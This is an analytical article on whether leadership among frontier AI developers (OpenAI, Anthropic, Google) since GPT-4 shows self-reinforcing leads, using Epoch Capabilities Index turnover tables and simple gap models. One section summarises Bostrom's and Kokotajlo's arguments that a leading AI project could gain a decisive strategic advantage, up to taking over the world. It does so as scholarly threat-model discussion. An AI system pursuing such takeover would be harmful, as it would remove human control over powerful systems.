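# Turnover in frontier AI leadership since GPT-4 as evidence against self-reinforcing leads

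## What is a self-reinforcing lead, and who expected one?

The frontier is the highest capability any general-purpose AI model has reached at a given date, and frontier developers are the few companies whose models are at or near it. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021; and Google. Unless stated otherwise, the frontier here includes only publicly released models, because outsiders can rarely test unreleased ones.

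Comparisons between these companies often start from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next and is then tuned by its makers to follow instructions. Anthropic released its first Claude chatbot the same month, but GPT-4 was the most capable model the public could use, so OpenAI began this period with a clear lead. Well before 2023, people had argued about what would happen to such a lead. Some expected rivals to erode it, while others expected that a lead in AI would at some point become self-reinforcing.

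### Gaps, lags and turnover

A lead is the advantage of the most capable developer over the next, and it can be measured as a capability gap or a time lag. A capability gap is the difference between two developers' models at one date on some scale, such as a test score. A time lag is how long after the leader a follower reaches the same capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used both measures in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He judged the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3 model to be close in performance to American models seven to ten months older, which is a lag. He also estimated a gap, putting V3 roughly a factor of two behind those models on the curve that relates training cost to performance, a figure he thought generous to DeepSeek.

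The frontier's rate of progress links the two measures. If the frontier rises by 10 points a year, a 5-point gap is a six-month lag. If everyone's progress then doubles to 20 points a year and the gap stays at 5 points, the lag drops to three months, even though the follower has not gained any points on the leader.

The choice of scale can also make a lead appear to grow. Suppose two developers each double their stock of useful ideas every six months, and one started six months earlier. Their stocks are 200 and 100, then 400 and 200, then 800 and 400. The gap in ideas doubles every six months, but the ratio stays at two to one and the lag stays at six months. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal ratios, the gap would be constant. So a claim that a lead is growing means little without its unit, and a lengthening lag is less likely to be an artefact of the scale than a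 widening gap.

Turnover is a change at the top of a ranking. Model turnover counts every new top model, while company turnover counts only those from a different company than the model they displace. A developer that replaces its own top model four times in a year, while staying first, produces four model turnovers and no company turnover.

### When a gap feeds itself

A temporary lead fades as followers catch up. A standing lead lasts because the leader has a steady advantage, such as more computing power or better researchers, but being ahead does not itself widen the lead. A self-reinforcing lead widens because being ahead speeds up the leader's progress relative to its followers'. Standing and self-reinforcing leads are easy to confuse because in both cases the same company stays on top year after year.

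A short equation keeps them apart. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, models the rivalry between two economies over advanced AI. One of his equations tracks the technology gap between leader and follower. Without its term for what the leader learns by deploying AI more widely, it reads:

rate of change of the gap = φ + λ × gap

Here φ (phi) is whatever the leader gains each year regardless of how far ahead it is, and λ (lambda) is how the size of the gap affects its growth. When λ is negative, a wider gap closes faster, because followers have more to copy and more to gain from copying. A positive λ makes a wider gap grow faster, which Sytsma associates with an intelligence explosion, in which the leader uses its better AI to build better AI again. He illustrates the negative case with a λ of −0.14 a year, which would halve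 the gap in about five years if nothing else affected it.

Applying this to two AI companies and a scale of points requires some changes. Sytsma measures the gap in logarithms, and his φ is a temporary head start. Keeping φ constant allows for a lasting lead.

Take λ = −1.4 a year. The time in which a gap halves is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by 1.4, or about six months. Now give the leader a steady advantage φ of 7 points a year. At a gap of 5 points, catch-up removes 1.4 × 5 = 7 points a year, exactly what the leader adds, and the gap stops moving. A wider gap shrinks towards 5 points, with half of the excess disappearing every six months, and a leader that starts out level with its rival pulls ahead until it reaches the same 5 points. With λ = +1.4 and no φ, the gap doubles every six months. Starting each case from a gap of 10 points gives:

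| Kind of lead | φ (points a year) | λ (per year) | Start | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 0 | −1.4 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Standing | 7 | −1.4 | 10 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Self-reinforcing | 0 | +1.4 | 10 | 20 | 41 | 164 |

The company with the standing lead would still be ahead after twenty years, even though its lead would never have helped it pull further ahead. A lasting lead therefore does not prove reinforcement. A better test is how the gap changes after a disturbance. If the leader makes an unusually large jump, a standing lead drifts back towards its old size, while a self-reinforcing lead grows faster than before.

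A lost lead counts against reinforcement, because with a positive λ and no φ the leader keeps its place unless an outside shock displaces it. But λ summarizes many facts about the world that can change, including how quickly ideas leak, how easily rivals raise money and how much AI systems contribute to research. If followers overtook a leader while people did nearly all the research, that suggests λ was negative under those conditions. It does not settle the sign of λ under automated AI research, meaning research and development in which AI systems do most of the work that human researchers and engineers did.

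A self-reinforcing lead can also be lost if the follower has a steady advantage. Suppose λ is again +1.4, but the follower has an advantage of 7 points a year, perhaps because it owns more chips. The forces again balance at a gap of 5 points, but the balance is now unstable. A lead of 4 points shrinks and passes to the rival, while a lead of 6 points grows without limit. So a run of small, lost leads doesn't rule out that a larger one would have compounded. The unlimited growth is a product of the simple equation. Sytsma points out that if followers try harder the further they fall behind, the gap can settle at a very large but finite size.

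### The expectation that leads would compound

The best-known early source is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people would gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He compared the time needed to reach superintelligence with the front-runner's lead over the next project. If the climb is quick and the lead is long, the front-runner finishes before anyone else has properly started. According to a reader's 2020 summary of the book, a head start of months may be enough, and the winning system may then use its intelligence to stop others from challenging it.

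A decisive strategic advantage differs from a self-reinforcing lead, though people often discuss them together. Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" describes how large a lead is and what its owner could do with it. Self-reinforcement is one way for a lead to get that large, but a lead could compound for years and still fall well short of world domination.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, argued that a decisive advantage did not depend on a sudden leap. He granted for the sake of argument that AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, but still gave a chance of 30% or more that a single AI project would at some point be able to take over the world if it chose to.

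Kokotajlo's argument began with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the rest. If progress were ten times faster, a three-year lead would be enough, and at a hundred times faster, about four months would be. He used a toy model to argue that a project could get that far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project publishes or hoards its discoveries and can use its own hoard plus everything published. Since all projects share the public ideas, the one with the largest hoard leads, and its margin can grow even while the others together discover far more. If access to more ideas also speeds up discovery (a positive λ), the margin grows faster still.

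The model works only if the leading project can keep its discoveries to itself. Kokotajlo conceded that England had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he argued that a whole economy leaks far more than one company does. He saw no reason for leaks and spying to speed up tenfold just because research had. He also didn't expect the leading project to have to sell its discoveries early, since Google's parent company was then supporting its AI company DeepMind through losses of about a billion dollars a year.

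By 2023 Anthropic was reportedly making a version of this forecast to investors. TechCrunch obtained the company's pitch deck that April, and AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) relayed the contents. Anthropic wrote that the companies that trained the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It wanted to raise $5 billion over two years and planned to spend $1 billion on a model ten times more capable than any that then existed, which would take about 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train.

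That is a strong claim, but it is only about whether outsiders can catch up. Anthropic wrote of "companies" in the plural, so several leaders could go on overtaking one another without contradicting it. Anthropic also did not claim in the quoted passages that the gap would keep widening. If few others could afford billion-dollar training runs, a lead that never grew would also keep outsiders from catching up. (The deck did describe the planned model as an "algorithm for AI self-teaching", which hints at reinforcement but does not state it.) The forecast concerns the cycles *after* the 2025/26 models, so changes at the top in 2023 or 2024 do not test it. Anthropic was also using the deck to raise money, so it had good reason to make early investment sound decisive.

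Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which Willison (2025) linked in a weblog post of the same title on 29 January, argues for American controls on chip exports to China. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could not get those chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. He called it unclear whether that would last, but wrote that there was "at least the possibility" that, because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

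That advantage belongs to a group of countries. Amodei assumed that several American companies would have the chips they needed, so his forecast does not depend on any one of them staying ahead. It would be unaffected if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google traded the lead every month.

A stronger version of the claim circulates in policy debate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls it the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, once AI systems do most or all AI research, the pace of progress depends only on how good the best available systems are at research, so any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow, at an ever faster rate. The paper cites both the Anthropic deck and Amodei's essay in support, but neither goes that far. Anthropic forecast that others would fail to catch up, and Amodei raised a possibility.

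### The expectation that leads would erode

The opposing view starts from how technology has usually spread. In Sytsma's summary, economists expect rivals to invest, imitate and shift their resources, so early advantages wear away, and the main uncertainty is how long that takes. Kokotajlo, before arguing against the view, described a version he often met among people who think about AI risk. They held that sudden jumps in capability are very rare, and found it hard to believe that one project could produce more innovations than everyone else combined. They therefore expected progress to spread through trade and theft across many projects, each only slightly behind the next, and thought weaker parties could band together against the leader.

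An online reading group led by the researcher Katja Grace discussed much of this in 2014, when it covered Bostrom's chapter (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*). One participant quoted an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize everyone else's.

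Grace added that until an AI project's own system becomes the main source of its improvement, most of that improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed. Christiano disagreed with Bostrom, but accepted that a very fast change in capability would give its owner a decisive advantage, particularly if it took the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as an exception.

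Kokotajlo himself made the most damaging criticism of his 2019 argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, published by January 2021, he wrote that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time. He gave the example of two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when both reach full speed. Similarly, if every project hoards everything, the gap in ideas widens but the time lag stays the same.

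Sharing ideas makes a lead harder to keep. Suppose the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public work. Kokotajlo compared the public share to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between them still grows a little, but the lag in seconds shrinks dramatically. He concluded that holding a three-year lead through such rapid progress would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

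He still thought that doing about 30% of the relevant research when the acceleration began would probably be enough to give one corporation a decisive advantage. Much of the dispute therefore depends on what share of its progress a leader generates itself and can keep secret. That share may differ between a company of human researchers, who publish and change jobs, and one in which AI systems do the research privately.

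Frontier developers also had reasons to expect leads to erode. In the essay that raised the prospect of a durable advantage, Amodei also wrote that every frontier company regularly finds ways to get the same performance from less computing power. He added that both American and Chinese developers would soon apply whatever was new in DeepSeek's methods.

After GPT-4, advocates of diffusion could cite measurements. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments gain nothing lasting by dropping safety rules to win an AI race, because AI is software and its capabilities spread within months. He mainly cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If the gap was heading for zero, λ was about −1.4 a year and the gap halved every six months, as in the example above.

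However, two readings cannot show where the gap was heading. The same fall also fits a λ of about −1.9 with an American lead that settles at one percent. The readings compare two countries rather than two companies, and they cover little more than a year. They are therefore reasonable evidence that an American lead shrank quickly at the time, but much weaker evidence about how leads behave in general.

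## Which companies have led since GPT-4?

Rankings of individual models show which company was ahead, which Abiri's national percentages do not. The research institute Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held first place on the ECI between GPT-4's release and September 2026. A new model took first place every few weeks, but the leading company changed much less often, and OpenAI led for about four-fifths of the time. Other rankings sometimes put a different company first in the same month, mainly because they measure different things.

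### How three rankings order models

No single benchmark works for the whole period since 2023. Once the best models score close to 100% on a test, it stops telling them apart, and a test hard enough to separate the best models of 2026 would tell us little about those of 2023. Epoch AI gets round this by estimating one capability score for each model and two numbers for each benchmark: its difficulty, and a slope that describes how sharply results rise with capability. A logistic curve connects them:

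expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one with a capability of 160 should score 88%. Between capabilities of 180 and 190, the expected score rises by only about a fifth of a percentage point, so a test this easy is nearly useless for ranking models that strong.

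All of these numbers come from one joint calculation, which relies on overlap in the tests used for different models. If GPT-4 and a 2024 model were both scored on one test, and the 2024 model and a 2026 model were both scored on another, the calculation can compare GPT-4 with the 2026 model even though they have no test in common.

Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful. Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research organization METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete about half the time. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Some of those results come from developers, who may pick flattering ones, and Epoch tries to offset this with its own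 tests and independent leaderboards.

Epoch also recalculates the whole index as new data arrive. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (8 July 2026) announced seven new benchmarks that feed into the index. Such additions can slightly change the scores of old models and reverse the order of two models that are nearly tied.

On LM Arena, now usually called Arena, a user types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings much as chess federations rate players, so beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. On the usual chess scale, a model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, millions of people take part, and Arena has separate rankings for text, code and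 agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps). The ratings measure which answers people prefer, and people can prefer a well-written wrong answer.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on a fixed set of tests, much like an exam mark. The company Artificial Analysis runs the tests and chooses the weights. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a group of general tests 25% of the total. HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, contributes 10%. AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions, contributes 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate, meaning that a model rarely makes up answers it doesn't know. Someone who cared more about made-up answers could reasonably give the hallucination rate more weight and get a different ranking of models.

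Artificial Analysis also replaces tests from time to time, which changes every score, so scores are comparable only within one version of the index. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 53 and described that as 6 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies 47 for the older model, even though that model had not become worse. Astra's score has since risen to 57 on a later page from Artificial Analysis.

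The choice of ranking can decide who counts as the leader. On 7 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Arena's text, code and agent rankings, while OpenAI was tenth for text and Google seventh. Later that month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 61 points, although its hallucination rate had risen by 14 points to 50%. At that time The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol led the ECI. The Arena standings predate the release of both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the three rankings are not fully comparable. Still, OpenAI's lead seems specific to benchmarks, where it ranked first or second a few weeks after placing tenth for text with Arena's voters.

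### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The ECI is the most useful of the three for a long record because it puts models from 2023 and 2026 on one scale. GPT-4 led it for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI found in mid-2026 that no later model had led for nearly as long. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days. Seventeen models led between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. This count records a new leader whenever a model's estimated score exceeds the previous best, even slightly. Epoch notes that several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted.

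The table below shows the succession with scores from a newer Epoch AI edition, based on data from 1 September 2026. That edition dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025, but o1's 98 days in the lead imply 25 March, so the table uses the earlier date. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September, is too recent to be included. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that the model set an ECI record, and Epoch's September page on it lists a score of 167.

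| Date | Model | Company | ECI score | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 | 352 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 | 40 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 | 34 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 | 38 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 | 84 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 96 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 98 |
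| 25 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 | 22 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 55 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 | 58 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 61 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 42 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 | 23 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 56 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 28 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 49 |
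| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 47 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 86 |
| 3 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 167 | – |

The table has 16 leaders between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, one fewer than Epoch AI counted in the summer. The missing model is probably Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. On Epoch's summer scores, both models beat the previous leader, GPT-5.2 Pro, but Codex was 0.3 points ahead of Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6 would have counted as a leader for zero days. On the September scores, Opus 4.6 is 0.1 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro and never leads.

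### The same record by company

The table contains 18 model turnovers. In eight of them OpenAI replaced its own model, and the other ten were company turnovers. Rivals took first place from OpenAI in five of those ten, and OpenAI took it back in the other five. Anthropic and Google never displaced each other.

Adding up the days gives the following shares. The first pair of columns ends on the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and the second pair ends on the date of the September edition.

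| Company | Days to 9 June 2026 | Share | Days to 1 September 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,014 | 86% | 1,014 | 80% |
| Anthropic | 124 | 10% | 208 | 16% |
| Google | 45 | 4% | 45 | 4% |

GPT-4's long first year raises OpenAI's share of days in the lead but does not account for most of it. OpenAI still led on 72% of days from the release of Claude 3 Opus to 1 September 2026. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is uncertain, but using 31 March would move only six days from Google to OpenAI.

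The order of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro matters more. In mid-June, ProPakistani reported ECI scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. In the edition behind Epoch AI's finding on how long models lead, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points, and by September Fable 5 was ahead again by 0.8. If the order in the middle edition is correct, OpenAI did not lose first place in June, and its share up to 1 September is 87% instead of 80%. Anthropic's third and longest spell in first place therefore depends on a difference of less than one point.

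The median model leads for only seven weeks partly because OpenAI releases a better one every month or two. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two readings of Epoch's chart: GPT-4 was an outlier when it appeared, and competition has become much fiercer since. Competition has become fiercer among models, but this is harder to see among companies. After GPT-4, OpenAI's unbroken spells in first place lasted 72, 194, 216 and 180 days, while its rivals' lasted 40, 84, 22, 23 and 86.

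This pattern looks more like a lasting OpenAI lead with interruptions than a contest among three equal companies. It fits a self-reinforcing lead less well, since OpenAI lost first place five times in two and a half years. But it could also fit a lasting lead too small to survive a rival's well-timed release, and the number of days in first place doesn't measure the lead's size.

### How first place changed hands

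OpenAI's rivals needed most of 2023 to get near GPT-4. In the September edition, Epoch AI scores Anthropic's Claude 2, from July 2023, almost 7 points below GPT-4, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, from December, more than 9 points below. OpenAI did not beat GPT-4 in that time either. Its June 2023 update scored about 4 points lower than the original, and the first GPT-4 Turbo scored very slightly lower. GPT-4 therefore led for 352 days both because competitors needed time to catch up and because OpenAI released no stronger model. Claude 3 Opus then passed GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, and a new version of GPT-4 Turbo put OpenAI back in front 40 days later.

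Anthropic took the lead again in June 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI overtook it in September with o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), to work through a long chain of steps before answering. The record rose by 6.6 points with o1-mini and by another 6.0 with o1 in December, the two largest increases in the table. Anthropic did not lead the ECI again for 21 months, although the September edition lists 13 models it released in that time.

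Google first took the ECI lead in March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, two years after GPT-4's release. OpenAI's o3 overtook it after 22 days, and newer OpenAI models took the lead three more times before Google regained it with Gemini 3 Pro in November. OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 five days earlier. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "code red" and sped up work on the next model. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and its Pro version regained the lead 23 days after Google had taken it.

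Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.5 that November. It scored 3 points below Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI, so it does not appear in the table. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, it ranked first with 80.9%, compared with 80.0% for GPT-5.2 and 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to the companies' own figures. Anthropic could therefore be ahead in coding, a large part of its business, while trailing both rivals on the ECI.

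In early 2026 OpenAI set three new records within eleven weeks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra retook it in September by about 4.5 points. The two scores come from different editions, but leading models' scores had shifted by less than 2 points between the summer and September editions, so Astra probably does rank above Fable 5.

In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI introduced the model as the world's most intelligent. But on the Artificial Analysis index it tied for first with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53, though it cost about 40% as much per task. Models that tie on the index can still differ clearly on individual tests. In the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about long professional documents and gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion. Astra scored 33.2% and Fable 5.1 scored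 26.2%.

### The autumn of 2026

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn and Gemini 4 Carbon in October. Carbon held first place on the Artificial Analysis index until November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Fable 5.2's score as 65. Over the summer and autumn, the lead on that index went from Anthropic to a tie between Anthropic and OpenAI, then to Google, then back to Anthropic. This is much closer to free rotation among three companies than anything in the ECI table, though it covers only about five months.

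Individual tests do not all favour Fable 5.2. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists results for the three companies' newest models at the time:

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |

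Google's model ranks last on the first test and first on the second. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the commentator thezvi thought Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, for most everyday uses. He recommended Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks. If that is right, changes in which model leads matter mainly to people with unusually hard tasks.

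Anthropic's lead in November is based on one index. GPT-6 Astra set its ECI record in September, before Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 came out, so that record doesn't show how it compares with either. Arena's July standings are even older. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also came out in November, which is another reason to treat first place that month as provisional.

### Meta and xAI

Two other American companies, Meta and xAI, have come close to the top of the ECI without leading it, and no Chinese developer has led it. Meta was the nearest challenger in mid-2024 with its Llama models, which anyone could download and run, but it then fell far behind. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the nearest a year later. Each gap below is the difference between a model's score and that of the ECI leader on the day the model was released, using Epoch AI's September scores.

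| Company | Model | Date | ECI score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1.0 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | 11.6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | 6.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 7.3 |
| xAI | Grok-2 | December 2024 | 130.8 | 5.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 0.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 149.2 | 9.4 |
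| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 6.3 |

Meta fell behind because its models barely improved while its competitors' did. Llama 4 Maverick scored 4 points more than Llama 3.1 405B, but in the nine months between them the leading score rose by almost 15 points, mostly through reasoning models. Switching to the Muse series then raised Meta's score by nearly 20 points in a year and roughly halved its gap to the leader. Since April 2026, Meta has improved at about the same pace as the frontier or slightly more slowly, so the gap has not narrowed further.

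xAI's record is less steady. Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's o3-pro, close enough that a slightly different set of benchmarks might have put it first. OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks later and moved the record up by 2.5 points. By the following April xAI was more than 9 points behind, and it had recovered about a third of that by August. Its brief approach to the top gave it no lasting place there, and Meta's long absence did not prevent a partial return.

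By November 2026 Meta was also competing on price. It released Muse Ember at $0.10 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads), while Anthropic was charging $8 per million for Fable 5.2. PYMNTS describes Muse Ember as a model for repetitive tasks that a larger model has planned.

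## What does frequent turnover show about the distance between companies?

Two companies can swap first place every few weeks for years while the distance between them stays the same. Turnover depends on when companies release models as well as on how close they are. Frequent turnover therefore suggests that the leaders are close, but not that followers are gaining on them.

### Turnover from release dates alone

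Suppose companies A and B are equally capable and each improve by 15 ECI points a year. (The real frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.) Each company releases a model every three months, and B's releases come six weeks after A's. Each model is as good as its maker can build on the day of release. When B releases a model, A's latest is six weeks old. Six weeks of progress is about 1.9 points, so B takes the lead by that much. Six weeks later, A retakes it by the same margin. The lead changes eight times a year, although neither company is gaining on the other.

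If A has a constant advantage, the margins change before the ranking does. The table gives the score of each new model minus the score of the other company's latest one:

| Month | New model from | Companies level | A ahead by 1 point | A ahead by 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | B | +1.9 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| 3 | A | +1.9 | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| 4.5 | B | +1.9 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| 6 | A | +1.9 | +2.9 | +4.4 |

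If A has an advantage of 1 point, worth about three and a half weeks of progress, B still takes first place with every release and keeps it for six weeks. The number of turnovers and each company's days in first place are therefore the same as when the companies are level. With an advantage of 2.5 points, or two months of progress, A never loses first place, because B's new models cannot beat A's six-week-old ones. B stops taking first place when A's advantage reaches 1.9 points.

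Alternation therefore limits how far ahead either company can be. If a rival's new model beats one that is six weeks old, the older model's maker was less than six weeks ahead. But alternation doesn't show whether the distance is shrinking or growing, and it can even continue for a while as a self-reinforcing lead develops. Suppose A's advantage starts at 0.5 points and doubles every six months. For about eleven months, the advantage stays below 1.9 points and first place changes hands exactly as if the companies were level, but after that B never leads again.

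The ceiling also depends on how often companies release. If A and B each released every six weeks, three weeks apart, the leader would change twice as often with no change in their relative strength. Faster release schedules may explain some of the increase in turnover since GPT-4.

The margins are more informative than the number of turnovers. If two companies are level and progress at 14 points a year, a new model should beat its rival's by 14 points times the older model's age in years. Any difference from that is an estimate of one company's advantage. Here is the calculation for the six company turnovers on the ECI since the start of 2025:

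| New leader | Company | Age of displaced model (days) | Margin if level | Actual margin | Implied OpenAI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 98 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 22 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 42 | 1.6 | 2.8 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 23 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 47 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 86 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 1.2 |

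The average is an OpenAI advantage of about 0.9 points, or a little over three weeks of progress. That would explain how OpenAI could lose first place repeatedly and still hold it most of the time. The estimate is probably too low, though, because the table includes only rival models that reached the top. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.3 points below GPT-5 Pro, which was 48 days older, so the implied OpenAI advantage is about 2 points. For Claude Opus 4.8, in May 2026, the same calculation gives more than 5 points.

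### Small margins and large errors

These margins are small compared with the errors in the scores. The median margin across the 18 model turnovers on the ECI is about 2 points, and Claude 3 Opus, o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 each took the lead by less than 1 point. In its September edition, Epoch AI gives Fable 5 a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, which Fable 5 displaced, is 159.0 to 164.9. GPT-4's interval is more than 9 points wide.

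If the errors in the two scores were independent and roughly bell-shaped, there would be about a 61% chance that Fable 5 was really stronger than GPT-5.5 Pro. The chance would be about 54% for Claude 3 Opus against GPT-4, the first time in the record that the lead passed from one company to another. The true figures may be somewhat higher, since scores from the same tests share some of their errors.

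Errors of this size help explain why Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro swapped places between editions of the index. In the summer edition, Epoch AI gave both models intervals 11 to 12 points wide. By September, new data had raised Fable 5's score by 1.5 points and GPT-5.5 Pro's by 0.4. The 1.5-point revision was about twice the margin that makes Fable 5 a record holder.

The new leader's interval lies entirely above the old leader's in only two of the 17 turnovers up to Fable 5: o1-mini over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1 over o1-mini. Only the first was a company turnover. Overlapping intervals make the exact sequence of leaders and the implied advantages in the table above uncertain, though they don't prove that two models are equal. The overall rise of the frontier is much more certain. Even the bottom of the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is 9 points above the score of GPT-5, which was released eight and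 a half months earlier.

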